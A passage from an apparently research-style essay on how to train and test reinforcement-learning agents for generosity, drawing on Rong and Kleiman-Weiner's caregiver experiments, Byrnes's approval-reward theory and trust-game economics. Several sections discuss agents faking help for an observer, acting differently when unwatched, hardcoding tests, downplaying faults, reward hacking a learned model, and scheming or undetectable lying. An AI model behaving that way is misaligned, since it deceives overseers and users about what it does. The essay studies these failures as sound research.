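Here $\rho_i$ is a reciprocal term, such as the Reciprocator's or a penalty for defecting on a partner that has just cooperated, and μ is its weight. The designer records each term's value during training and checks how the agent behaves with either one switched off.

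Morri and colleagues' method comes closest to this, although it changes value estimates instead of rewards. Its cooperative policy puts weight on the partner's payoff, and its switching mechanism supplies the reciprocity. With the switching turned off, a selfish partner could easily exploit the agent in the prisoner's dilemma, while the results in CleanUp-Lite suggested that punishment might be unnecessary there. The researchers didn't try keeping the punishment while removing the weight on the partner's payoff.

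The Reciprocator and LASE don't separate cooperation from repaid reciprocity. In each, a single quantity determines both whether the agent helps its partner and how that help depends on the partner's behavior, so removing that quantity leaves a selfish agent. Inequity aversion, which compares payoffs, has a similar problem.

Recording the reward terms isn't enough to show whether reciprocity is sustaining cooperation. In the worked example of the Reciprocator, the reciprocal reward is zero when both players have helped, although the partner may keep cooperating because it could otherwise lose that help. A designer who saw a string of zeros might wrongly conclude that reciprocity no longer mattered.

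Setting λ or μ to zero after training has no effect, because a trained policy doesn't use its reward. The designer can retrain the agent with that weight at zero, but this produces a different agent. To test the same policy at different settings, the designer can follow Baker in varying the weights during training and letting the agent observe them.

It's best to test the agent with both terms, with each term alone, and with neither. Suppose λ = 0.2, so that the λ term adds 0.6 to the value of helping in a known last round, and the reciprocal term adds another 0.6. With both terms, helping is worth −1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = +0.2. With either term alone it is worth −0.4, so the agent stops helping whichever term the designer removes. A designer who tested only one removal would attribute all of the helping to that term.

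Setting μ to zero removes only the repayment that the designer added. Help may still be repaid by partners or through reputation, so the version with λ alone still needs testing in settings where neither is possible.

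## Rewards from an observer, and what remains when the observer leaves

An observer outside the game can also repay help. When a person, or a grading model standing in for one, rates an agent's behaviour, the agent earns reward for help that the observer sees and likes. Hiding names or shuffling partners won't remove this reward, because it doesn't come from the other players. The agent may learn either to help or to earn approval, and the two can lead to very different behaviour once the observer makes mistakes or leaves.

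### Approval as repayment

Suppose a selfish agent plays the donation game once with each partner, and an observer adds 2 to the agent's reward for each act of help it sees. If the observer watches a fraction v of the rounds and the agent can't tell which, helping changes the agent's expected reward by −1 + 2v, so the agent helps everyone once v exceeds one half. If the agent can tell which rounds are watched, it does best by helping only in those rounds, whatever the value of v. An agent that puts a weight of λ = 0.5 on its partner's payoff gains 0.5 by helping even when nobody is watching. When v exceeds one half, all three agents help in every watched round.

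The observer also creates an incentive to fake help. Suppose the observer watches every round, but the agent can pretend to help, which lowers its reward by only 0.2 and fools the observer with probability f. A selfish agent gets −1 + 2 = 1 from real help and an expected −0.2 + 2f from pretending, so pretending is better when f exceeds 0.6.

Some weight on the partner's payoff protects against this. With λ = 0.5, real help is worth 2.5, and pretending is never worth more than 1.8. An agent with λ = 0.3 would also choose real help (worth 1.9) over pretending. But it would refuse to help with no observer, because helping would then be worth −0.1. So an evaluator who finds no faking can't conclude that the agent would help unobserved.

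### The act, the outcome and the observer's opinion

An observer can reward the act of helping, the outcome for the person helped, or whatever leaves the observer with a good opinion. Take an AI system that helps a user repair a faulty program. Each choice of reward leaves a different way to score well without helping:

| What earns reward | Measure | How the system could game it |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Number of repairs attempted | Make many changes that fix nothing |
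| The outcome for the user | Number of tests the program passes | Write code that recognises the tests and gives the expected answers |
| The observer's opinion | The user's rating | Play down the faults that remain |

Rewarding the outcome is closest to what the designer wants, but it works only as well as the outcome is measured. An observer has to judge the outcome from what is visible, so the agent can easily end up rewarded for the observer's opinion of the outcome.

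*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current AIs routinely hardcode test cases and downplay issues to score well. This is a researcher's description, not an experimental result, and it doesn't establish how a system that learned to please a grader would treat someone who needed help when no grader was involved.

### A caregiver who leaves

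*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies what happens to helping behavior when the observer leaves, using simulated agents as a model of how children keep the values they learn from adults. In the experiments, a "caregiver" gives an agent social rewards during the first phase of training, then is absent for the rest while the agent continues to learn.

In the helping experiment, the agent shares a 5-by-5 grid with another player, whose goal is a green square. Seven blocks turn the grid into branching corridors. A boulder sits at the junction with the most branches, and the player and its goal are at dead ends on opposite sides of it. The player walks to the goal whenever a path is open and otherwise stays where it is. Only the agent can pick up the boulder and put it down elsewhere, so the player can't reach the goal without help.

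The caregiver rewards the agent only when the other player reaches the green square. The environment gives the agent nothing for helping, only a small penalty for moving forward, and the other player cannot repay the agent.

The caregiver left after 2,400 episodes. The ordinary learner, trained with PPO, had learned to clear the path by then, but it quickly stopped. Without the caregiver, helping used up steps and earned no reward, so further training made the agent less likely to help.

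A policy doesn't use reward after training ends, so the result applies only to agents that keep learning. A deployed system that no longer learns could still stop helping when the observer leaves, but only if it can detect that the observer is gone and has learned to act differently in that case. The caregiver was present for the whole first phase, so these agents had no chance to learn to help only when watched.

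Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave other agents an internal social reward model. While the caregiver is present, the agent stores the social rewards it receives and trains a second neural network to predict them from the current state and action. Zero rewards are much more common than positive ones, so the training batches balance the two. When the caregiver leaves, the network's predictions take the place of the missing rewards:

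$$U = R_e + P R_s + (1-P) R_i.$$

Here $R_e$ is the environment reward, $R_s$ the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ the internal prediction. $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise.

The agents with this model kept helping after the caregiver left, in newly generated layouts and across ten training runs. This help is generous by the definition used so far, because it lowers the agent's environment reward and no one repays it. But "the observer has gone" is a misleading description of the training set-up, because the agent now has a working copy of the observer's reward.

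### How well the copy works

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner ran their more demanding tests in a simpler task, where the agent walks to the green square itself and no one needs help. Each episode allows 20 steps. Each move forward has a penalty of 0.045, turning has none, and the caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 when the agent reaches the square. The basic version had three blocks as obstacles, and the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. The ordinary agent's performance then fell to zero, while the agent with the internal model did as well as one whose caregiver had stayed.

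In the generalisation test, agents first trained with a caregiver for 6,000 episodes on grids with one block. They then trained for another 6,000 episodes on grids with five blocks, using only the internal model's rewards. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner scored them on 100 new episodes by the reward the caregiver would have given. One comparison group did no further learning after the one-block grids. Another trained on the five-block grids with the caregiver's true rewards.

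The agents with the internal model did significantly better than the agents that had stopped learning, and did not differ significantly from the agents with true rewards. With ten runs per group, the second result is only weak evidence that the internal model was as good as the true rewards. The agents with the internal model also beat those that had stopped learning on all but one of a handful of hand-picked layouts, and on that one every group was already doing about as well as possible.

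The internal model probably transfers better than the policy because it only has to rate reaching the square as good, while the policy has to produce a sequence of moves that suits the new layout. The agent can then learn the new moves by trial and error. This suggests that an agent might keep a helpful goal when its habits of helping no longer work, provided it can go on learning. The five-block test didn't involve another player, though, so the evidence for *help* carrying over is limited to new layouts of the same kind.

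The copy can also be inaccurate enough for the agent to exploit. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained some internal models on one twelfth of the data, again in the walking task. After the caregiver left, agents with these models earned more and more internal reward while reaching the goal less and less often. They were reward hacking a reward they had learned themselves, by walking in loops that their internal models wrongly rewarded.

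Small errors in the model's reward estimates are enough to make an agent circle. A loop of four forward moves and four turns reduces the reward by 0.18, so circling earns more than standing still if the model overestimates the reward by slightly more than 0.02 per action on average. The agent can repeat the loop for as long as the episode lasts, and training will find such loops because it reinforces whatever gets a high predicted reward.

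In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's measurements, each doubling of the number of social rewards in the training set reduced the model's squared error about tenfold. If that rate held over the whole range, a model trained on one twelfth of the data would have nearly 4,000 times the squared error. They suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more social reward is smaller than what the caregiver gives up to provide it. A designer could apply the same rule, but would need to estimate how much harm an inaccurate model would do after the observer leaves, which will usually be hard.

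### Learning to move boulders

The caregiver in the helping experiment doesn't reward the agent until the other player arrives. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that it might be more natural to reward the agent as soon as it has moved the boulder, since its part is then over. A person teaching a child might do this. But unless the agent can infer why it is being rewarded, it will learn that moving boulders is the goal, when the caregiver meant it only as a means.

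The two rewards would be hard to tell apart in their game, because the boulder blocks the path in every starting layout. They would lead to different behavior if the boulder were already out of the way, or if moving it would trap the other player. An agent rewarded for the outcome has no reason to move the boulder in those layouts, but an agent rewarded for moving boulders does. If the second agent gets the reward each time it clears a path, it could even put the boulder back and clear the path again.

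Rewarding the act does make it easier for the agent to learn which action earned the reward, because the reward arrives at once and doesn't depend on what the other player does next. In a long task, a designer may have no practical alternative. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner think a more sophisticated learner would work out whether a caregiver approves of an action for its own sake or for what it leads to, but they didn't build one.

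Rewarding the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the agent has to learn from examples what the outcome is. The same difficulty affects the reward models used to train language models. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note the resemblance to their internal model, and they cite work by Tien and colleagues in which models of this kind learned features that only correlated with people's preferences. A reward model for helpfulness might learn to favour a warm tone if the helpful answers in its training data happened to have one.

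### Sympathy and approval

An internal model, even an accurate one, predicts the caregiver's reward, so whether it amounts to concern for the other player depends on what the caregiver rewards. In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, drew a related distinction between sympathy reward and approval reward as part of a theory of human motivation drawn from neuroscience. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of innate drives and proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces much of social behaviour. The theory is speculative because nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons in this circuit, and Byrnes hasn't tested it on trained agents.

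Sympathy reward makes people feel good when someone they care about seems to be doing well, and bad when that person seems to be suffering. Approval reward makes them feel good when someone they like or admire thinks well of them or what they are doing, and bad when that person disapproves. Imagined situations can trigger both. When people picture how a friend would react, they immediately get a weaker version of the feeling, and Byrnes thinks this is where pride comes from. It would explain why people follow norms when they are alone.

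It is useful to separate three rewards for an artificial agent: approval it receives, approval it predicts when the observer is away, and the partner's outcome. The table shows what the agent has an incentive to do under each one, assuming the reward is large enough to outweigh what the agent gives up to earn it.

| Situation | Received approval | Predicted approval | Partner's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
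| Observer present and judging correctly | Help | Help | Help |
| Observer gone for good | Refuse | Help | Help |
| Observer present, would disapprove of useful help | Refuse | Refuse | Help |
| Observer present, would approve of a useless gesture | Make the gesture | Make the gesture | Do nothing |

Removing the observer therefore identifies an agent that depends on actual approval, but it can't distinguish an agent that acts on predicted approval from one that cares about its partner. Telling those two apart requires a situation where the observer is wrong about what would help. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's game, the caregiver was never wrong, because it rewarded exactly the outcome the other player was heading for.

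A reward for the partner's outcome also has problems. In Byrnes's account, sympathy gives people a reason to relieve suffering, but also to look away from it, to see the sufferer as unimportant or an enemy, or to persuade themselves that nothing is wrong. A powerful AI with only sympathy reward might put everyone on drugs that made them blissful, whether or not they wanted it. Byrnes thinks approval reward holds people back from such things because it leads them to respect others' wishes and take pride in doing so, so he is interested in giving an AI both rewards.

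### Would approval reward work in an advanced AI?

Byrnes has serious doubts about it, and has set out the arguments on both sides.

One worry is that decent behaviour may depend on a slight chance of being found out. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A much more capable AI could tell lies that nobody had a realistic chance of detecting, so imagining being caught might not deter it. Worse, an AI that wanted people to admire it in the long run could manipulate them into doing so.

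He also expects the wrong lesson to be easier to learn than the right one. Suppose a person approves of an AI's answers, most of which are honest. Every approved answer came across well to that person, but some were dishonest, so "come across as honest" fits the rewards better than "be honest". The same problem arose in the donation game, where the selfish agent learned to fake help as soon as faking required little enough sacrifice and was convincing enough.

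The main reply is that pride doesn't aim at getting approval. Byrnes notices that he worries about telling untruths even when the listener wouldn't mind, and that he happily disagrees with people in public when he knows it will annoy them. People also try to act in ways that a religious figure or cartoon character would admire, and no one can win a cartoon character's approval by manipulating it. Gaining more power over people wouldn't necessarily give an AI a reason to abandon motives like these.

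The pessimist replies that people often do go wrong when they have unchecked power or no company, so pride may need occasional contact with people who can disapprove. Byrnes himself concludes that motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the learner acquires them in the right way. He is most hopeful about starting from something the AI already finds rewarding. For example, an AI with a built-in dislike of confusion might come to take pride in being clear and honest with others. This is his favourite plan for such an AI, though he expects it to fail.

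Byrnes draws his examples mostly from introspection, which is weak evidence about artificial learners that might have no equivalent of pride. He uses approval reward to explain even why people save up for a car, and one critic objected that it could then explain almost anything. This matters less to a designer, who would write the reward and could check when the agent receives it. A more damaging objection for AI is that approval works only on an agent that cares about the people giving it. People know that birds have preferences but don't much care what birds think of them, and an AI might treat human opinion the same way.

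### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Most rewards in use today are what Byrnes calls "behaviorist", meaning roughly that they depend on what an agent does and what happens as a result, but not on what it is thinking. A penalty for lying therefore punishes only the lies that somebody detects. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such rewards will eventually produce AIs that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to do harm. He thinks approval reward in humans avoids this problem because it also responds to a person's private thoughts.

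By that definition, the caregiver's reward is behaviourist, and so is an ordinary reward for a partner's payoff. But critics have asked whether the argument also applies to rewards that depend directly on an agent's thoughts, since the agent might learn to produce whatever thoughts score highly. Byrnes accepts that it applies to at least some such rewards. The argument is about which motives a reward would favour in the long run, so it doesn't settle what a particular agent has learned from its training.

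Redwood Research describes several rival answers to that question. A powerful AI might pursue reward for its own sake, have a collection of habits that training happened to reinforce, or have an unrelated long-term goal. All of these can lead to behaviour that scores well in training, but they have different consequences for help given under observation. An AI pursuing reward would stop helping once it knew that no one was grading it. One with reinforced habits might carry on. One with a long-term goal would help as long as a good reputation was useful to it.

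Language models complicate this further because they learn from human writing before this training begins. Byrnes accepts that they behave, at least to some extent, as if they had something like approval reward. Researchers disagree about whether this would last in more capable models, and he doesn't take a side.

Varying the training tasks could stop an agent from learning to move boulders when it should be helping. If helping sometimes means moving a boulder, sometimes leaving it alone and sometimes opening a door, no single act will earn the reward every time. But the agent can still earn it by working out what the observer rewards and doing that. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when training favours reasoning about reward over simply acting well. In that model, more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to take over, even if it is rare at first.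 This is only a hypothesis about real systems, but if it's right, adding variety could stop the boulder-moving while making approval-seeking more likely, unless some of the added tasks also make the observer's opinion differ from what actually helps and reward the agent for what helps.

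## Testing whether a trained agent helps without repayment

Designers can't tell from the reward alone what an agent has learned, so they have to test the trained agent in situations where helping earns it nothing in return. Experimental economists have studied the same problem in people since the 1980s. Their games separate some of the motives for helping, and the disputes over their results show what can go wrong in such tests.

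### Dictator and trust games

In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A selfish player would give nothing. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 616 versions of the game and found that people gave away 28.3% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing and 17% split the money equally.

The trust game lets the other person respond. In the standard version, a sender and a receiver start with $10 each. The sender can send any part of the $10, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Each dollar sent therefore costs the sender $1 and gives the receiver $3, as in the donation game. A selfish receiver would keep everything, and a selfish sender who foresaw this would send nothing. They would end up with $20 between them, when they could have had $40 if the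 sender had sent everything.

*Cultures of Kindness* (Johnson and Mislin) pooled 84 trust games. Senders sent 51% of their money on average, and receivers sent back 37% of what they got. These figures don't show why people sent or returned money. A sender might hope to get back more than they sent, or might be happy to give up $1 so that a stranger gets $3. A receiver might want to repay the sender's kindness, or to share with someone who now has less.

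### Separating the motives with three games

Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated these motives by comparing the trust game with two dictator games. In one, senders had the same choice as in the trust game, but receivers couldn't send anything back. In the other, only receivers had a choice. Both players started with the unequal amounts that the trust game had produced, but no sender had chosen to give the receiver anything. A different group of about 30 pairs of students played each game, and not even the experimenter could tell who had made which decision.

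| Game | Average sent | Average sent back |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | $5.97 | $4.94 |
| Receiver cannot send anything back | $3.63 | – |
| Sender has no choice | – | $2.06 |

Senders sent $2.34 less when they couldn't be repaid, so about 39% of what they sent in the trust game seems to have depended on possible repayment. The other 61% is generosity by the definition used here. Cox counts sending as trust only if it exceeds what people would give with no chance of repayment, so the fact that 26 of 32 senders sent something in the trust game is not by itself evidence of trust.

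Receivers sent back $2.88 less when the sender hadn't chosen to help them. Cox calls this difference positive reciprocity. Here it counts as conditional cooperation, because the receiver moves last and can't be repaid. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) describes the shares due to expected repayment and reciprocity as relatively small, which is fair for the senders' 39% but not for the receivers' 58%.

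The evidence is stronger for senders than for receivers. For senders, the difference was significant at the 1% level in all three of Cox's statistical tests. For receivers, the three tests gave p-values of 0.018, 0.061 and 0.219, the last of which is not significant at any usual level.

Two online replications had similar results. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017) repeated the three games with $1 instead of $10. Senders sent 62 cents when repayment was possible and 36 cents when it wasn't. Receivers sent back 63 cents in the trust game and 54 cents when the sender had no choice, a difference that could easily be chance. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference for senders but no significant one for receivers. It's therefore fairly well established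 that the possibility of repayment makes people send more, but much less clear that receivers in this game are responding to the sender's choice.

How much people still help when they can't be repaid also varies with the game. EconPort, an online economics library, describes a trust game by Cox and Deck in which senders could only choose between trusting and not trusting. When repayment was possible, 17 of 30 senders trusted the receiver, but only 2 of 30 made the same choice when it wasn't. An evaluator who ran only this game would conclude that people are hardly generous.

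The comparison assumes that people's preferences stay the same across games. A referee for the 2004 paper objected that each game might bring a different norm of fairness to mind. There is now some evidence for this. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked people how they saw these games and found that their views of the same game differed quite a lot, depending partly on the order in which they played.

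### Fixed partners and strangers

Economists have also tried to remove repayment by changing people's partners, usually in a public goods game, where each member of a group decides how many tokens to put in a shared pot. In James Andreoni's 1988 version, groups of five played ten rounds, and each token in the pot paid half a token to every member. For each token contributed, the contributor therefore lost half a token and the other four members gained two in total.

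If people contribute in order to be repaid, fixed groups should contribute more than groups that the experimenter reshuffles after every round, but Andreoni found the opposite. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) lists 13 such comparisons. Fixed groups contributed more in five, reshuffled groups contributed more in four, and the other four showed no difference.

Andreoni and Croson's best explanation is that reshuffling makes people's choices more erratic without changing how much they like to give. Some of what looks like cooperation is also confusion. In a later experiment, Andreoni paid players according to how their earnings ranked against other players'. Contributing could then only lower a player's rank, so any contributions had to come from misunderstanding. By this measure, confusion accounted for at least a third of all cooperation in the ordinary game, and a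 taste for cooperation accounted for at least 43%.

Even a clear fall in help among strangers would have two possible explanations. An agent that wants repayment has less reason to help a stranger, but a conditional cooperator might also help less because it expects less help from strangers. Studying how behavior changes with experience doesn't fully separate these explanations. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports that people who played dozens of repeated prisoner's dilemmas cooperated less and less when the payoffs couldn't sustain cooperation. But Andreoni and Croson report that many people already knew free riding was profitable before they tried it, and started only after they had failed to get others to cooperate.

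### Is laboratory generosity an artefact?

Supporters of strong reciprocity argue from experiments like these that many people help cooperators, and pay to punish everyone else, with nothing to gain. Critics, including the philosopher Francesco Guala, reply that such behaviour may be an artefact of the laboratory. There are several versions of this objection:

- People spend their lives dealing repeatedly with others who remember them, so they might bring habits to a single anonymous game that make sense only outside it.
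- People might give because the experimenter is watching. When procedures hid each person's choice from the experimenter too, dictators gave about half as much.
- People might give because giving is the only thing the game lets them do. Some experiments also let dictators take money from the other person. Engel found no significant effect of this option, but a 2014 re-analysis of the same data by Zhang and Ortmann found that it significantly reduced giving.

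The usual reply to the worry about being watched is that people still give when their choices are hidden. The senders in Cox's experiment gave strangers $3.63 with their choices hidden. People also don't seem to send money only because they haven't thought about it. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing used a questionnaire to prompt strategic reasoning before a trust game, and to their surprise it didn't reduce the amount people sent.

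Brazilian shrimpers who contributed more in a public goods game also cut larger holes in their buckets, which let young shrimp escape and so preserved the shared stock. In Ethiopia, groups of herders with more conditional cooperators planted more trees. These studies are good evidence that the games measure cooperative tendencies that exist outside the laboratory, but much weaker evidence of help without repayment, because shrimpers and herders live among people who can repay them for years.

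The argument over punishment is harder to settle. Supporters say that effective punishment is rarely needed, so observers will rarely see it. Critics object that the theory can't be tested if seeing punishment and not seeing it both count as evidence for it. The experiments show that people help strangers in the laboratory without the prospect of repayment, but not how often they would do so elsewhere.

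The objection about habits applies to trained agents too, since an agent that learned from tit-for-tat partners to help everybody would pass most tests of generosity. But unlike economists, an evaluator can look up how the agent trained, stop it from learning during the test, and clear its memory between tests. The evaluator can then test the same agent under every condition, in any order, without one test affecting the next.

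### Six tests for a trained agent

The tests below use the donation game. Before every test except those with a single meeting or a partner that always refuses, the agent plays ten ordinary rounds with a partner that always helps. Later partners can see a public record of the agent's choices unless the test hides it.

- Known last round: the agent can see that no rounds remain with this partner. As calculated earlier, a selfish agent then gains nothing by helping.
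- Single meeting: the agent meets a partner once, with no history between them.
- Hidden act: the partner gets the benefit but can't tell that it came from the agent, and the public record omits the choice.
- Partner unable to repay: the partner loses the ability to help, although there are more rounds to come.
- Partner who always refuses: the partner could help but never does.
- Varied cost and benefit: the act is hidden, no rounds remain, and the evaluator changes c and b from trial to trial.

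The table gives the expected behaviour of five kinds of agent. The repayment-seeker cares only about what its current partner will do for it, and the reputation-seeker only about what later partners or observers will do. The generous agent puts enough weight on its partner's payoff to help at c = 1 and b = 3.

| Test | Repayment-seeker | Reputation-seeker | Conditional cooperator | Generous agent | Agent that helps from habit |
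|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Single meeting | Refuses | Helps | Helps if it expects help | Helps | Helps |
| Hidden act | Refuses | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Partner unable to repay | Refuses | Helps | Helps unless it treats inability as refusal | Helps | Helps |
| Partner who always refuses | Stops helping | Depends on what earns a good record | Stops helping | Helps | Helps |
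| Varied cost and benefit | Refuses throughout | Refuses throughout | Helps, and may ignore cost and benefit | Helps when the benefit is large enough for the cost | Helps throughout |

No single test separates all five explanations for an agent's help: repayment-seeking, reputation-seeking, conditional cooperation, generosity and habit. If the agent helps in a round it knows is the last, it isn't seeking repayment. If it still helps when the act is hidden, it isn't seeking reputation either. Pairing it with a partner who always refuses to help then separates conditional cooperation from generosity. Only varying how much the agent gives up and how much its partner gains can separate generosity from habit.

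When an agent is tested with a partner who always refuses to help in return, the evaluator should record the agent's help in each round. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, which combined 68 studies of more than 8,000 people, found that how often a partner reciprocated was by far the strongest influence on how people learned to trust. An agent might similarly help at first and stop after enough refusals. Its help in the first round reflects what it expects from a new partner, so the evaluator should look for generosity in the later rounds.

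The range of costs should include some very small ones. The earlier agent with λ = 0.2 refuses to help when c = 1 and b = 3, but it should help if c falls to 0.1, because helping is then worth +0.5. A selfish agent should still refuse. Estimating λ from the full pattern of choices requires a statistical model, which the next section describes.

The three-game design also suggests how to tell conditional cooperation from inequality aversion. The evaluator can run two versions of a known last round. In one, the partner chooses to help, so the agent gains 3 and the partner loses 1. In the other, the game makes the same changes to their payoffs automatically, and the agent can see that the partner had no choice. An agent that only compares payoffs will act the same way in both versions, but a conditional cooperator should help more when the partner chose to help.

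### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent helps in 184 of 200 trials (92%) when its partner can repay it, and in 70 of 200 trials (35%) when its partner can't. The difference is 57 percentage points, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of

$$0.57 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{200} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{200}} = 0.57 \pm 0.076,$$

or about 49 to 65 points. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. If the two conditions differed only in whether the partner could repay, then removing repayment reduced this agent's help by more than half.

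An entirely selfish agent and one that wants to help as much as before could both help in 35% of trials without repayment, so this rate alone doesn't show how generous the agent is. The selfish agent would reach 35% if it failed to notice the change in 38% of these trials. It would help in 92% of those, as usual, and refuse whenever it noticed, for an overall rate of 0.38 × 0.92, or 35%. The agent that still wants to help would have the same rate if taking away the partner's ability to help also blocked the agent's path in 62% of trials, because it would help in 92% of the remaining 38%.

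Repayment-seeking may not account for all 57 points either, because some conditional cooperators would also help less. Individual trials are worth checking as well as the average, because an agent that always helps in a third of the layouts and never in the others is quite different from one that helps a third of the time in every layout.

The interval also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 200 trials in each condition were 20 games of ten rounds, and the agent always made the same choice throughout a game, there would be only 20 independent observations per condition. The interval would then widen to about 33 to 81 points. The difference would still be clear, but the estimate would be much less precise. However many trials there are, they test only one trained agent. To draw conclusions about the training method, the designer would have to train several agents from different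 random starts and test each one.

### How the tests can mislead

The agent may not understand that repayment is impossible. When Mayo and colleagues tested people, they paid them to answer ten questions about the rules and found that the number of correct answers made essentially no difference to the results. Most trained agents can't answer questions, but their choices can show whether they use the relevant information. To test whether an agent recognizes a known last round, the evaluator can give it a task with the same round counter but no partner, in which it can give up 1 now to receive 3 in the next round. An agent that understands the counter will stop giving up 1 when no rounds remain. If it continues, its help in the last round of the donation game is no evidence of generosity.

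The agent will usually need some training on this task, but that training doesn't teach it whether to help anyone. Passing is only moderately reassuring, since an agent could use the counter in one task and ignore it in another. So it's also sensible to run the tests on an agent trained to be selfish in settings both with and without repayment. If that agent keeps helping, it probably can't tell from the test that repayment has stopped.

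Lack of skill produces the opposite error, making a willing agent look selfish. To check for this, the evaluator can test whether the agent performs the same act for its own benefit. In the boulder game that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner used, for example, the evaluator could put the agent's own goal behind the boulder. If the agent clears the path for itself but not for the other player, it has the skill and isn't using it to help. If it can't clear the path for itself either, its failure to help isn't evidence about its motives, and the evaluator should leave that layout out of the comparison.

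An agent may also behave differently in a test because of features that appear only in tests. People respond to such features too. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined 162 trust games with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount people sent depended significantly on whether their counterpart was simulated. In the earlier analysis of 84 games, differences in procedure explained about 40% of the variance in trust.

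A sham test can measure this effect in agents. The evaluator copies everything unusual about the test, such as a new layout, a new partner and a fixed number of trials, but leaves repayment possible. Suppose the agent in the worked example helps in only 60% of sham trials. The unfamiliar surroundings then account for 32 of the 57 points, and removing repayment accounts for the other 25. A sham test won't detect an agent that can tell real tests from sham ones, so the evaluator should also mix trials without repayment into ordinary play, where the missing repayment is the only difference. This problem is harder with language models because they may have read about these games.

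Finally, the agent may help regardless of the cost and benefit. To check for this, the evaluator sets the benefit to zero, so that "helping" lowers the agent's payoff and does nothing for the partner. A generous agent that understands the game should then stop helping. Suppose the agent in the worked example still presses the help button in 60 of 200 such trials (30%). Only 5 of its original 35 points would then depend on the partner gaining anything. The interval for those 5 points would be about −4 to 14, so there would be no good evidence that the agent was responding to the partner's benefit.

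## Estimating how much an agent weighs others' outcomes

After establishing that an agent helps without repayment, an evaluator can measure how much it would give up to help. In the donation game, this means estimating λ, the weight the agent places on others' outcomes. Inferring λ from the agent's choices requires assumptions about how the agent chooses.

### From helping rates to a weight

Trained agents usually act with some randomness. A common assumption is that an agent chooses an action more often the more the action is worth to it, with a number β setting how consistent it is. If no repayment is possible, helping is worth λb − c, and the probability p of helping satisfies

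$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta(\lambda b - c).$$

Suppose an agent helps in 73% of trials when c = 1 and b = 3, and in 27% when c = 1 and b = 1. The log-odds of helping are then about 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Solving β(3λ − 1) = 1 and β(λ − 1) = −1 gives λ = 0.5 and β = 2. The first rate alone wouldn't determine λ, because it also fits λ = 1 with β = 0.5.

We learn less per trial from a perfectly consistent agent. If it always helps at c = 1 and b = 3, we learn only that λ is above 1/3. We would have to raise c until the agent stops helping, which for λ = 0.5 happens at c = 1.5.

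These estimates assume that we know what the agent itself gets from each choice. An agent that values pressing the help button for its own sake would also help more often, and we could mistake this for weight on its partner's outcomes. In larger games, evaluators may have to estimate both what each agent values and how much it cares about the others.

### Why one group leaves several explanations open

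Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard approach to this problem. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with an agent's behaviour and inferring a reward that would explain it.

Many different rewards could usually explain the same behavior. An agent that always helps a tit-for-tat partner may be selfish and expect repayment, may put a weight of λ = 0.5 on its partner's outcomes, or may value the act of helping.

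Some of the ambiguity remains however much data we collect. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a family of rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and produce the same behaviour. Since shaping doesn't change which policy is best, watching the policy can't show whether the reward includes it. The difficulty remains with several agents, and *DIML* (2026) describes it as a central theme of research on inferring rewards in games.

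*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that a single fixed pair of policies can be too little evidence to infer an agent's true reward, or even a reward that predicts how the agent would respond to others.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what we want the estimate for. If the selfish agent and the λ = 0.5 agent will only meet tit-for-tat partners, either explanation predicts their behaviour well enough. To predict what happens when repayment stops, an evaluator needs more varied evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses one way to get it, which is to combine data on an agent's behaviour across several tasks.

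### Watching each agent with different partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, keep the task the same and change the partners. They assume that each agent maximises the fixed-weight reward described earlier, its own payoff plus λ times the average of the others' payoffs, and that λ can differ between agents. They call the agent's own payoff its intrinsic reward, which here means what the agent wants for itself, not a bonus added by a designer. A negative λ means the agent prefers others to do badly. If both players in a pair have λ = −1, the game is zero-sum.

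Observing an agent with a second partner can rule out explanations that fit its behaviour with the first. In the donation game at δ = 0.9, a selfish agent and one with λ = 0.5 will both usually help a tit-for-tat partner, but only the agent with λ = 0.5 will usually help a partner who never helps.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. They consider n + 1 agents playing in groups of n, each observed in two groups. If every agent's two groups differ enough, the observed policies determine each agent's λ exactly and its intrinsic reward up to a constant. In a two-player game, three agents playing in three pairs can be enough.

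The two groups "differ enough" if they meet the rank condition. In each state, the agent's partners affect where each of its actions is likely to lead. A different reward could explain the same behaviour if we changed our estimate of how good each state is for the agent. The condition holds if the only such change that fits both groups is adding the same constant to every state's value. Replacing a partner with another that behaves identically therefore doesn't help meet the condition.

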